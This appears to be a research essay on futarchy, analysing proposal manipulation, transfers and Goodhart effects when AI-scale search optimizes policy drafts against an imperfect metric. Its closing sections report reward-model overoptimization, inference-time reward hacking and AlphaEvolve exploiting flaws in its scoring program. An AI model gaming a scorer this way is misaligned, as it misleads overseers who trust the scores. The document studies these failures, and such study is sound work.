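Hanson's further safeguard is to randomly reject about 5% of the changes that would otherwise pass. This does much less harm than adopting changes at random, and he expects it to give good estimates of what happens without a proposal. He acknowledges that the estimates for adoption could still be biased, and the campaign's inflated "pass" price is one such bias. A reader asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the random decision for this to work. They probably would, because if half of all proposals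 would fail anyway, only about one rejection in twenty would be random, and the "fail" price would still mostly reflect the ordinary rejections.

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* proposes a stronger version. In a large, randomly chosen share of cases, the operator would cancel the bets and the organization would follow the prices. In the rest, the bets would stand and the organization would decide at random. This would remove the bias, but the organization would lose an average of $280,000 each time it randomly chose to run the campaign.

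### Paying to get a proposal approved

If a policy benefits its proposer enough, the proposer can spend part of the gain on pushing up the price. In the post's example, a proposer asks for $1 million from the treasury for their own consulting company, for strategy work the organization doesn't need. Skeptics think the token will be worth $0.98 if the proposal passes and $1.00 if it fails. To clear the 2% hurdle, the proposer buys every "pass" token on offer at $1.02, overpaying by 4 cents per token.

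If other traders sell 10 million tokens, this costs the proposer $400,000 and leaves a net gain of $600,000. Opponents would have to sell 25 million tokens to eliminate the gain. If the proposal fails, the operator cancels the "pass" trades and the proposer loses only the cost of submitting it.

Hanson argues in the 2007 text that people can't buy policy this way. When traders with enough money see that someone is buying for reasons other than information, they will sell to that person until the price comes back down. If they can't tell why the person is buying, they will overestimate the strength of these other motives about as often as they underestimate it, so manipulation adds noise but no bias on average.

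According to the post, probably too few people would sell. Selling a "pass" token means agreeing to give up the asset for cash if the proposal passes. A holder who thinks the payment is a small mistake may still prefer to keep the asset. Letting outsiders bet against the proposal would help, but they would risk losing money to a proposer who knows more than they do.

Evidence is mixed on whether traders correct manipulated prices. In early 2024, according to Solana Compass's *The Rise of MetaDAO*, Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 of MetaDAO's tokens below the market price and spent $250,000 trying to push the proposal through. Other traders willingly sold to him at prices they considered absurd, and the proposal failed. But *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) cites a study by Rasooly and Rozzi in which manipulated prices in prediction markets stayed distorted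 for 60 days, especially in markets with few traders and little volume. MetaDAO's proposal markets were also small, with roughly $100,000 to $500,000 of trading each when Hawkins made his attempt.

A commenter on the Ethereum forum argued that holders would resist more than the consulting example implies. If someone can take 2% of an organization's value once, people will expect it to happen again, and the token will lose much more than 2%. The commenter's example was a developer who asked Kleros, another crypto organization, for a job at above-market pay while it was cutting costs. The salary might have cost 1 or 2% of the organization's value, but the commenter would have valued the token 5 to 10% lower if the proposal had passed.

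For the consulting payment, a discount of that size makes the "pass" token worth $0.90 to $0.95. The proposer then overpays by 7 to 12 cents a token, or $700,000 to $1.2 million on 10 million tokens, and the scheme loses money at the upper end of that range.

Distbit, the post's author, replied that every later proposal faces the same hurdle, so approving one bad payment doesn't make the next any easier to approve. The commenter answered that the approval would still show that bad payments can pass, which is a good reason to value the token less. Distbit accepted that this effect could protect the organization, but pointed out that it is a form of decision selection bias, so removing the bias would weaken the protection. Distbit also thought that many holders would keep their tokens even at the larger discount. The dispute is about how many holders would sell, which probably varies a lot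 between organizations.

### The transfer problem

A policy can enrich its proposer and still deserve to pass. In *Futarchy and the Transfer Problem*, Hanson considers proposals that combine a real improvement with a costly grab, and admits that he hadn't given them enough thought until recently.

In his example, total value is 100 and someone finds a clever policy that would raise it to 105. They can also add transfers to the policy. Each transfer gives their own group 4 and takes 5 from everyone else, which lowers the total by 1.

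| Transfers added | Total value | Group's gain from transfers | Others' loss from transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 104 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 103 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 102 | 12 | 15 |
| 4 | 101 | 16 | 20 |
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 25 |

With four transfers, the package still raises the total by 1, so it can pass, and the group gains 16. A fifth transfer would make the package no better than the status quo, so it would fail.

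A group that expects to gain 16 would be willing to spend at least 15 on finding the clever policy. If it does, the total ends at 86, 14 below where it started. Accurate prices don't prevent this, because the group has already spent the 15 by the time traders see the proposal. Traders compare 86 with the policy to 85 without it and correctly approve.

Some uses of futarchy avoid the problem because nobody can add anything to the question being decided. Hanson mentions using markets to veto a chief executive's big decisions, or to regularly reconsider a standard list of options. The danger arises when anyone can buy the right to have their own text considered.

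The choice of metric also affects which proposals pass. In *Futarchy Details*, Hanson imagines an organization that has raised $100 and whose metric is the total capital invested in it over the next twenty years. Someone proposes to invest another $1 in return for 60% ownership. Unless the deal scares off later investors, it raises the metric and should pass. Hanson called such redistribution the hardest issue he knew of. As one remedy, he considered letting early proposals ban certain kinds of redistribution in later ones.

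Readers suggested using the share price as the metric, since existing shares lose value when someone else gets 60% of the company for a dollar. Asset futarchy already does this, and MetaDAO's traders rejected Pantera Capital's offer to acquire tokens in February 2024, according to Blockworks' *MetaDAO is making markets into its government*. But Hanson replied to the readers that even a metric based on owners' average return lets some owners take from others.

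### Amendments and a share of the gain

Hanson would have the markets also evaluate a version of each proposal with the transfers taken out, if independent analysts could reliably write one. Since they may not be able to, he suggests letting other people write it. Proposers would bid at auction for the right to submit the next bill. After the winner submitted a bill, anyone could pay a set fee during a short pause to propose a variation with different transfers. The markets would then estimate the effect of every version, and the government would adopt the best one or none. The original proposer would get a share of the estimated gain from whichever version passed.

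In the example, the group submits its package worth 101, and someone else proposes the same policy without the transfers. That version is worth 105 and wins. The group loses its 16 but collects a share of the improvement of 5. If the group expected this, it would no longer spend 15 on the search.

One reader objected that this might also discourage worthwhile searches, because someone who could find the improvement by spending 1 might not bother if other people will remove the transfers. Hanson answered that a 25% share of 5 would pay 1.25, more than the search would cost. But that share wouldn't cover a search costing 3, which would also be worth doing for an improvement of 5. Raising the share to cover more expensive searches would also mean paying more for the cheap ones.

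Another reader pointed out that in ordinary legislatures, special interests often use amendments to get favors into a bill. Hanson's design offers some protection, because a version with a wasteful favor should score lower than the version without it. This works only if traders notice the favor and it is wasteful enough to affect the price.

Another objection was that amendments might be unnecessary. If a package with four transfers passes, anyone can propose a new bill to reverse them, which should also pass because it would raise the total by 4. Hanson replied that amendments would be cheaper to propose than new bills, narrower in scope and less well rewarded. The reader asked who would enforce the narrower scope, since deciding whether a clause is merely a transfer means judging whether it raises welfare, which the market is supposed to do. This is a fair criticism of the limit on scope,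 but it still helps to deal with transfers before a bill passes, because a later bill can't easily recover money the government has already paid out.

### Cheap search, with and without rivals

Suppose that an AI system can find the clever policy for 0.1 instead of 15. A lone proposer still adds four transfers, and the total ends at 100.9. The country gains 0.9 instead of losing 14, so cheaper search removes nearly all the waste. But the proposer's group still takes 16 from a policy that could have raised the total by 5.

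AI might also help proposers find transfers that waste less. If each transfer cost others 4.5 instead of 5, it would lower the total by only 0.5, and the package could include nine of them and still be an improvement. The group would then gain 36, while the total would rise to 100.5, before subtracting the cost of the search. Less wasteful transfers are also harder to compete away. Removing a transfer that barely lowers the total would raise the package's score only slightly, so traders may not be able to tell the two versions apart.

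Rivals with the same tools can do a lot to limit the wasteful kind. Once a proposal is public, a rival can have an AI system copy the idea and cut the number of transfers from four to three. The new version is worth 102, so it beats the original, and it can still give the rival's own group 12. Someone else can then offer a version with two transfers, and so on until none are left. The people who would lose 20 also have a reason to take part. When a loss falls on thousands of people, hiring lawyers to draft an alternative is rarely worthwhile for any of them, but spending a few dollars on an AI system may be. Fees for submitting a proposal could cancel this advantage.

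Competition of this kind also gives proposers a much stronger incentive to raise the metric. A lone proposer stops at 101 because any further improvement would reduce their group's 16. Competing proposers reach 105, and the next one can win only with a draft that scores higher. If they earn a share of the estimated gain, they earn as much from a trick that only raises the official number as from a policy that improves people's lives.

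## How a larger search widens the gap between the metric and what people value

When tricks and real improvements raise the metric equally, a search for high scores will find some of each. The effect of a larger search on the balance depends on how common very large errors in the metric are, and on whether policies can raise the metric by using up something it leaves out.

### The best of N drafts

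Suppose that adopting a draft would change value by V and the metric by

M = V + u

where u is the part of the change in the metric that doesn't reflect any change in value. A law that turns unpaid childcare into paid work has a positive u. A law that cleans up a river the metric ignores has a negative one. Across the pool of possible drafts, V and u are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. Prices are accurate, so the draft with the highest M wins.

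The term u includes only errors that someone could foresee from a draft. It excludes the random sampling error in next decade's household survey, because nobody can pick a policy to match that error.

M has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points, so the winner's expected M is about 1.41 times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. V and u vary equally, so on average each makes up half of the winning score.

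| Drafts | Expected maximum of N standard draws | Metric (M) | Value (V) | Overstatement (u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Increasing the search from ten drafts to a million triples both the overstatement and the gain in value. Under these assumptions, people should still want the larger search, as long as they remember that the official figures show twice the real improvement.

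Value makes up half of the winning score here because V and u have the same spread. In general, its share is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(u)). If the standard deviation of u is three points instead of one, the share is only a tenth, as with the noisy prices in the earlier model.

Decision analysts call this kind of overstatement the optimizer's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that when someone ranks options by imperfect estimates and picks the top one, its estimate tends to be too high, even if every estimate was unbiased beforehand. In their simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision maker expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. This gap shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, a finding that Smith and Winkler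 kept in their 2007 correction, which changed some of the paper's other numbers.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The analyst starts from a belief about how good such options usually are and moves every estimate toward it. In the table above, this means halving M. As with noisy prices, this corrects the forecast but doesn't change which draft wins.

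The metric also becomes less useful for comparing the best drafts with one another. Its correlation with value is 0.71 across the whole pool, about 0.30 among the top 1% of drafts, and below 0.2 among the top one in a million. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this a benign Goodhart effect, because the correlation falls toward zero but value keeps rising.

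### When a few errors are enormous

Extreme errors are very rare under a bell curve but much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose V still follows a bell curve, but the chance that the error u exceeds x is 1/x³ for any x above one. An error above 10 then occurs in one draft in a thousand, and an error above 100 in one draft in a million.

| Drafts | Error that about one draft exceeds | Winner's value, bell-curve errors | Winner's value, heavy-tailed errors |
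|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 3.4 | 0.04 |

The kind of error hardly matters when there are only ten drafts. With a million, the winner scores about 100 on the metric but is barely better for people than a draft picked at random.

This is because drafts reach high scores differently under the two distributions. When V and the error both follow bell curves, a score of 7 most likely combines about 3.5 of each, because a 7 in either one alone is far rarer. When the error is heavy-tailed, a score of 100 needs only an error that occurs once in a million drafts, whereas a V of just 6 occurs about once in a billion. So the top draft nearly always has a giant error and an ordinary V.

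*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both patterns for a rule that accepts any option scoring above a threshold, assuming that value and error are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and value has a sufficiently thinner tail, the expected value of an accepted option approaches the average of the whole pool as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential curve and value has no upper limit, that expected value instead grows without limit.

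A law written at random would probably leave people worse off than the status quo. If a larger search returns a winner that is no better than the pool's average, adopting it would do the same damage.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes selection from a "large set of proposals", each with a true score and a measured score, under several error distributions. When true scores lie between 0 and 1 and errors are exponentially distributed, stricter selection helps up to a point and then makes no difference. When errors follow a power law like the one above, the true score rises at first as selection gets stricter, then drops sharply to what it would have been with no selection.

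They use these cases to suggest a rough limit on selectivity. If the correlation between metric and value is ρ, it may be counterproductive to pick a smaller fraction of the candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1). The limit is about half the candidates for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. For the limit to be as low as 1%, the correlation must be 0.99995. If the formula is extended to picking the best of a million drafts, the correlation would have to be within a trillionth of 1. The rule applies only to certain kinds of error, but it shows that a correlation that sounds high gives little reassurance about a very large search.

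Heavy tails can also make the metric more reliable. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if value has a thicker tail than the error, the correlation between the metric and value among the top candidates approaches 1. This would happen if a few reforms were vastly better than the rest and no scoring error were nearly as large. Even when the error has the thicker tail, the damage may begin only after heavy selection. In one of their examples, it begins after about 22 bits of selection, which means picking the top-scoring draft out of about four million. A human drafting office would never produce that many drafts, but an AI system might.

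### When the metric leaves out something scarce

Raising a metric often sacrifices something the metric doesn't measure. The ranking-driven colleges in *Issues with Futarchy*, for example, might close every department except engineering and computer science to raise their graduates' earnings. The earnings figures would be accurate, but the colleges would no longer teach other subjects that people value.

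Suppose a government divides a budget of 100 between roads, which the metric counts, and parks, which it doesn't. The value of a split to people is √roads + √parks, so each extra unit spent on either one adds less than the last. The government now spends 20 on roads and 80 on parks.

| Roads | Parks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (now) | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

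A moderate push for roads helps people. Beyond an even split, each further increase does harm, and once roads get more than 80, people are worse off than at the start.

Suppose each draft budget is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 100 on roads. On average, a single draft is worth 13.3. Of ten drafts, the one that scores highest on the metric spends about 91 on roads and is worth 12.2. The highest-scoring of a thousand is worth 10.3, and the highest-scoring of a million is worth 10.0. Each of these larger searches leaves people worse off, even though prices are perfect and the statistics contain no mistakes.

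Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, resources are limited, and an optimizer tries to raise a score based on only some of them. If the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible level. This is because if parks still had any money, moving some of it to roads would raise the score, so the optimizer would not have finished.

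Their worked example is a service that recommends content. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The designers can score only two of them. Whichever two they choose, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough must be either infeasible or undesirable, and at least one unmeasured attribute must be able to fall very low. The budget example doesn't meet the second condition, because parks can't receive less than nothing, so value can't fall below 10.

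Neth makes this criticism in *Against Proxy Optimization* and proposes a simpler test called Actual Balance. A case meets this test if some unmeasured good is now above its minimum and every state achievable with the available resources with that good at its minimum would be worse than the status quo. Fully maximizing the metric then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The budget example meets the test because the current split is worth 13.4 and spending nothing on parks is worth 10.

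It would fail the test if people cared three times as much about roads, so that value was 3√roads + √parks. The current split would then be worth 22.4, spending everything on roads would be worth 30, and the best split, 90 for roads and 10 for parks, would be worth 31.6. Maximizing the metric would fall slightly short of the best outcome but still be much better than the current split. So the harm depends on how much the omitted goods matter and how far they can fall from their present level.

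The simplest fix is to add parks to the metric, following Hanson's sensible advice to leave out nothing that matters. A rough measure of parks replaces a systematic omission with an error, and if that error follows a bell curve, a larger search becomes helpful again. But *Issues with Futarchy* points out that broader measures are often easier to manipulate. If the metric includes a survey in which people rate their lives from 1 to 10, firms could run advertising that changes what people mean by a 7. The error could then be heavy-tailed.

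Another repair is to keep revising the metric. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can produce steady improvement if the optimizer wastes nothing, the designers always score the attributes that matter most at the moment, and the world changes slowly enough for them to react. Neth objects that this requires the designers to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and that designers who could do so would hardly need a simplified metric. Neth prefers the looser rule of stopping when things get worse, but admits that it is often hard to tell whether they are getting worse and why. In futarchy, the elected representatives would have to revise the metric or decide when to stop.

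### Four types of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures into four types. In its basic model, which is close to futarchy's rule, a regulator who can't observe the true goal permits any state whose metric reaches a threshold.

The first table shows regressional Goodhart, in which choosing a high M means choosing a high u along with a high V. Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable with any inexact metric. The example with independent, heavy-tailed errors is also regressional Goodhart, although there the error makes up nearly all of the score.

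Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people first observed the link between metric and goal. The budget example fits because a statistician who had seen only budgets with 10 to 50 spent on roads would find that the metric and value always rose together, and would have no data on what happens at 95.

In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the metric in a way that weakens or bypasses its connection to the goal, for example by drilling pupils for a test.

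Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with their own aims. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator's metric is the true goal plus an error X. Before the regulator selects on the metric, an agent who knows this keeps only the cases in which X multiplied by the agent's own benefit is high. A proposer could search drafts the same way and submit only those that both enrich their firm and have a large favorable error. The firm's profit is unrelated to X across the whole pool of drafts but correlated with it among those submitted, so when the market selects for a high metric, it also selects for the firm's profit.

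The types of Goodhart failure call for different remedies. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest to correct, because a Bayesian adjustment handles it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, since behavior can change sharply outside the familiar range and past data can't show where that will happen. The AI models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) were not capable of adversarial Goodhart, and the paper warned that its results might not hold once models were.

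### Which assumption fits policy

Bell-curve errors seem reasonable for modest proposals, such as a package of technical changes to building codes, when the scoring errors come from many small, unrelated sources. Heavy-tailed errors suit a metric with loopholes. For example, the $100-bill law could add almost any amount to a badly designed measure of GDP. The trade-off case probably fits national policy best when the metric is narrow and the search is strong. This is because land, labor and public money are limited, and many ways of getting more of what the metric counts take these resources away from something else.

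This is open to dispute, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that every gain in one attribute requires a loss in another, which rules out free improvements. Real governments leave many such improvements unmade. A better land-use law, for example, might both raise incomes and make cities more pleasant. A larger search could therefore bring large benefits for years before it ran out of such policies and began to sacrifice unmeasured goods. Hanson would add that a broad metric leaves little unmeasured.

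Whether the metric's errors would be heavy-tailed is also debatable. Hanson's contracts scale the metric to lie between 0 and 1, so no error can be infinitely large, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the failure they describe. They also point out that a stock-trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. Similarly, a capped national metric would score a very good policy and a spectacular one alike. Even a bounded score can behave as if it were heavy-tailed if errors can get large enough before reaching the bounds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that feedback between a decision and the world it changes can produce heavy tails.

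A simulated recommendation algorithm that gradually changes what its user likes illustrates the danger. The metric underestimated how much the user's tastes would change. Across 100,000 randomly chosen versions of the algorithm, the metric and the user's true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest metric scored 61,099 but gave true satisfaction of only 986, while the best version available would have given 56,539. The simulation is relevant to policy because policies also change the behavior that statistics describe, but a toy simulation is weak evidence of how often this happens.

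The weakest assumption is probably independence, meaning that a draft's error has nothing to do with its value. Kwa and colleagues accept that real cases seem to violate it, and they show how fragile the comforting result for thin-tailed errors is without it. Suppose the metric is exactly right about very good and very bad policies, and has a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of two points for policies whose V lies between −1 and 1. This metric is more accurate than one with the same error everywhere. But the highest scores now come almost entirely from mediocre policies with big errors, so a larger search can't push the winner's expected V above about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it works out at 1, because the best of the mediocre policies need the least help from error.)

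If value and error are related, things can get a lot worse than mediocre. For bell curves, Majka and El-Mhamdi derive how much value to expect from each point of a high metric score:

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of value, b is the variance of the error, and c is the covariance between them. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the formula gives the half from the first table. Now suppose the error varies more than value does (b = 4) and drafts with large errors tend to be bad for people (c = −1.5). The result is −0.25, so each extra point on the metric means a quarter of a point less value, and the best of a million drafts has an expected V of −1.7. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule this case out by assuming that value varies more than the error. That assumption may hold for a well-designed metric and ordinary proposals, but it is harder to rely on when proposers are looking for exceptions.

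Their example with heavy-tailed errors is also worse than the independent case. Large errors occur mainly where value is low, so strict selection drives value down to its minimum instead of back to the average. This happens faster when the tail is thinner, the opposite of what the independent models suggest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even more extreme case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value, but its tail is thicker for worse policies. As selection gets stricter, expected value falls without limit. A metric could pass every ordinary test for bias and accuracy and still have this flaw.

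All of these models also hold the pool fixed while N grows, but changing who writes the drafts changes the pool. People usually write policies that they think will do some good, so their drafts already have a higher V than random ones. An AI system instructed only to raise the metric would have no such tendency unless it acquired one in training. A thousand drafts from that system might be worse than a thousand from a legislature's staff, even if both sets went through the same market.

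### Adding the market's own errors

Prices are not perfectly accurate either. Let the price contain a further error e, independent of the rest and with the same standard deviation of one point:

P = V + u + e

The draft with the highest P wins, and V, u and e each supply a third of its price on average.

| Drafts | Price (P) | Metric (M) | Value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
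| 1,000,000 | 8.4 | 5.6 | 2.8 |

With a million drafts, the price indicates a gain of 8.4 points, the official figures later show 5.6, and people actually gain 2.8. The table keeps e the same size throughout, but traders with limited time and money would probably make larger errors if they had to price many more proposals.

The gap between 8.4 and 5.6 is a winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. This gap costs traders money, so they have a reason to cut their estimates by a third. The price of the winning draft then falls to 5.6, which is right on average. The remaining gap between 5.6 and 2.8 is the metric's overstatement, and trading doesn't correct it because the market pays according to M, so traders lose no money over it.

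To make the correction, traders need to know how much drafts in the full pool really differ. If they know this, cutting by a third is right no matter how many drafts the proposer discarded. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler use a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate this spread from the options themselves. Private search makes this harder, because traders see only unusually high scorers, which are a poor guide to the pool they came from. Traders could instead learn from the results of earlier policies, but this would take a long time if the metric measures outcomes decades ahead.

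### One winner or everything that passes

Hanson's rule adopts every valid proposal that meets its threshold, not just the best one. The best-of-N calculation still applies to conflicting proposals when switching between them is easy, because the highest scorer eventually replaces the others. But a government can adopt any number of proposals that don't conflict, so their total effect matters.

If proposers in the first model submit 1,000 compatible drafts whose effects add up, with accurate prices and a bar at zero, about 500 pass. Of these, 375 make people better off, by a total of about 340 points, and 125 make them worse off, by a total of about 58, for a net gain of 282 points. All of these figures grow in proportion to the number of drafts, so a million drafts would produce 125,000 harmful laws. By contrast, the value of the best single draft only triples between ten drafts and a million.

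The net result is positive because the average draft in this model is harmless. Suppose instead that the average draft would lower value by 2 points, with the same spread and errors that still average zero. The outcome for a million drafts would then depend heavily on the rule.

| Rule | Drafts adopted | Average value of each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt everything with M above 0 | about 79,000 | −0.68 | about −54,000 |
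| Adopt everything with M above 2 | about 2,300 | +0.21 | about +490 |
| Adopt only the draft with the highest M | 1 | +1.44 | +1.44 |

The search produces a good winner, but passing every draft that scores above zero produces a disastrous set of laws. A draft that scores just above zero in this pool is probably a harmful policy whose score was raised by error. For any draft, the expected V is M/2 − 1, which is positive only if M is above 2. The correct bar is therefore 2 points regardless of the number of drafts, but the harm from setting it wrong grows in proportion to that number.

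Market prices won't reveal this bar, because traders forecast M, not V. Hanson's sample threshold, which depends on the bid-ask spread, guards only against noise in prices. More active trading usually narrows the spread, which moves the threshold closer to zero. So a futarchy with very accurate prices might adopt more of these harmful policies, unless its rules also set a minimum gain in the metric.

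A minimum gain does less to prevent trade-offs. In the budget example, suppose roads start with 20 units and each proposal moves 5 units from parks to roads. Sixteen proposals in a row would raise the metric and pass. The first six make people better off, but the next ten make them worse off. Value returns to its starting level of 13.4 after the twelfth proposal and falls to 10 after the sixteenth. A minimum gain of more than 5 units would block each of these proposals, but a proposer could get around it by combining two of them.

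## What AI systems do when they search against a fixed score

A larger search may find better policies or bigger loopholes, depending on what kinds of errors the metric contains. Theory alone can't settle which, but experiments can at least show what AI systems find when they search against an imperfect score.

AI systems don't seem to have drafted the proposals in any published trial of a decision market, live or simulated. Projects that combine AI with decision markets use it for other tasks. The simulator *DMsim* uses a language model to create participants with conflicting views, who then trade shares on the outcomes of a decision. In the ETHGlobal hackathon project *Futarchy*, AI traders forecast a measure such as an organization's treasury balance with and without a proposal. The closest evidence on how AI would act as a proposer comes from systems that choose among many answers, evolve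 computer programs or set taxes in simulated economies.

### Choosing the best of many answers

AI companies train chatbots partly with reward models, neural networks trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a question and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This resembles writing many drafts of a proposal and submitting the top scorer.

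The classic experiment is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which OpenAI researchers published in 2022. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, used those to select answers, and checked the winners against the large model. As n increased, the true score rose, peaked and then fell. This formula fits the curve:

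R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

R is the gain in the true score over a randomly chosen answer, and d measures the strength of the selection. The constant α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further selection pulls it down. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also fit results for up to 60,000.

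According to the formula, the gain peaks when d is α/(2β) and disappears when d is twice that. Because d grows very slowly with n, the decline can take many more answers than the rise. The table shows what the formula gives if the peak comes at 100 answers.

| Answers compared | Share of the peak gain that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 | 86% |
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 92% |
| 60,000 | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 22% |
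| 5,200,000 | 0% |

Someone who stopped testing at 1,000 answers would see only a slight decline and might decide that a larger search was safe. Beyond about 5 million, the top-scoring answer would be worse than one picked at random.

Independent bell-curve errors can't produce this fall, so the researchers attribute it mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which strong selection reaches answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer makes answers better.

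Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to learn from, a reward model did barely better than chance. A larger answer-writing model started with better answers and so gained less from selection, but the gap between its measured and true scores was about the same as the smaller model's. If this carried over to futarchy, a better AI drafter wouldn't by itself widen the gap between a proposal's price and its value. But the experiment compared only two sizes of answer-writing model.

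### How much judgment a larger search needs

The 2022 experiment left open exactly how the safe amount of selection depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the amount of selection, which for best-of-n equals d² in the earlier formula. Once K passes ln M, further selection brings no further gain and may do harm. Since K also grows with the logarithm of the number of answers, comparing ten times as many answers calls for about ten times as many human judgments.

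They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for people. They trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest reward model, the best gain followed the square root of ln M with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.992. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact formula is less certain than the broad finding that returns to extra data diminish steeply.

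Both of these studies used another AI model's judgment as the "truth". *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead used questions with known answers. A small language model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model chose one.

| Test | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 | Accuracy at N = 512 with a penalty for unusual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% |
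| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| BBH-Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% |

On the reasoning tasks, choosing from 512 answers lost nearly all the accuracy a smaller search had achieved. The penalty in the last column comes from a second network, which learns to predict how the reward model internally represents typical answers. When the network's prediction is far off, the answer is probably unlike the typical ones, and the system lowers the answer's score.

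A futarchy could copy this by requiring a larger predicted gain from unusual proposals. But Yu and colleagues also found that ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer did even better on the two harder tests. This probably works because a language model that writes hundreds of answers to a mathematics question often repeats the correct one. There is much less reason to think the most typical policy is the best one, so penalizing unusual proposals might block valuable reforms along with the loopholes.

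Another approach is to limit the selection itself. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimizing an imperfect score must eventually lower the true one. Its method for finding how hard to select, HedgeTune, clearly outperformed ordinary best-of-n in its tests. A company can apply such a limit to its own chatbot, but a futarchy can't easily apply one to proposers, because the number of drafts they compare is private.

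Markets also differ from reward models because traders can learn. If traders keep losing money on a certain kind of proposal, they will pay less for the next one, whereas a reward model makes the same errors until someone retrains it.

The reward model may be a better match for the tool a proposer uses before submitting. Someone who wants to compare a million drafts can't have the market price them all, so they need an AI model that predicts prices. The prediction is the imperfect score, and the market price is the result the proposer wants. If the same curve applies, a large enough search will start to select drafts that score well because of the predictor's mistakes, which traders won't necessarily share. The proposer would then submit a draft with a very high predicted price and see it trade at a mediocre one.

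This limits private search more than the simple best-of-N model suggests. A futarchy might have a record of only a few hundred priced proposals, far fewer than the number of comparisons in these experiments. A modern language model has already learned a lot about policy and markets, so it could probably manage with less data than the reward models of 2022 needed. But to make good use of ten times as many drafts, a proposer might still need a much longer record of prices.

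### Evolving programs against a scoring program

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, separates generating candidates from scoring them, much as futarchy does. A language model edits computer programs, and a fixed scoring program, usually written by the user, runs and scores each one. The programs with higher scores become the starting points for the next round of edits.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). One problem was to place as many points as possible on a 64-by-64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. Other researchers had guessed that 112 points would fit but had spent months looking for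 an arrangement without success. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, after the researchers gave it advice about what the solution probably looked like.

In a search like this, a single call to a language model can lead to millions of candidates. In the mode the researchers used most, each program the model writes is itself a search method, with a time budget of, say, 100 seconds to find the best solution it can. On one of the easier problems, a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap model were enough to beat the published result.

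The researchers also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited weaknesses in the scoring program. For instance, some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a computer can check only finitely many points. A function that dips below zero between those points can score highly without being a valid solution.

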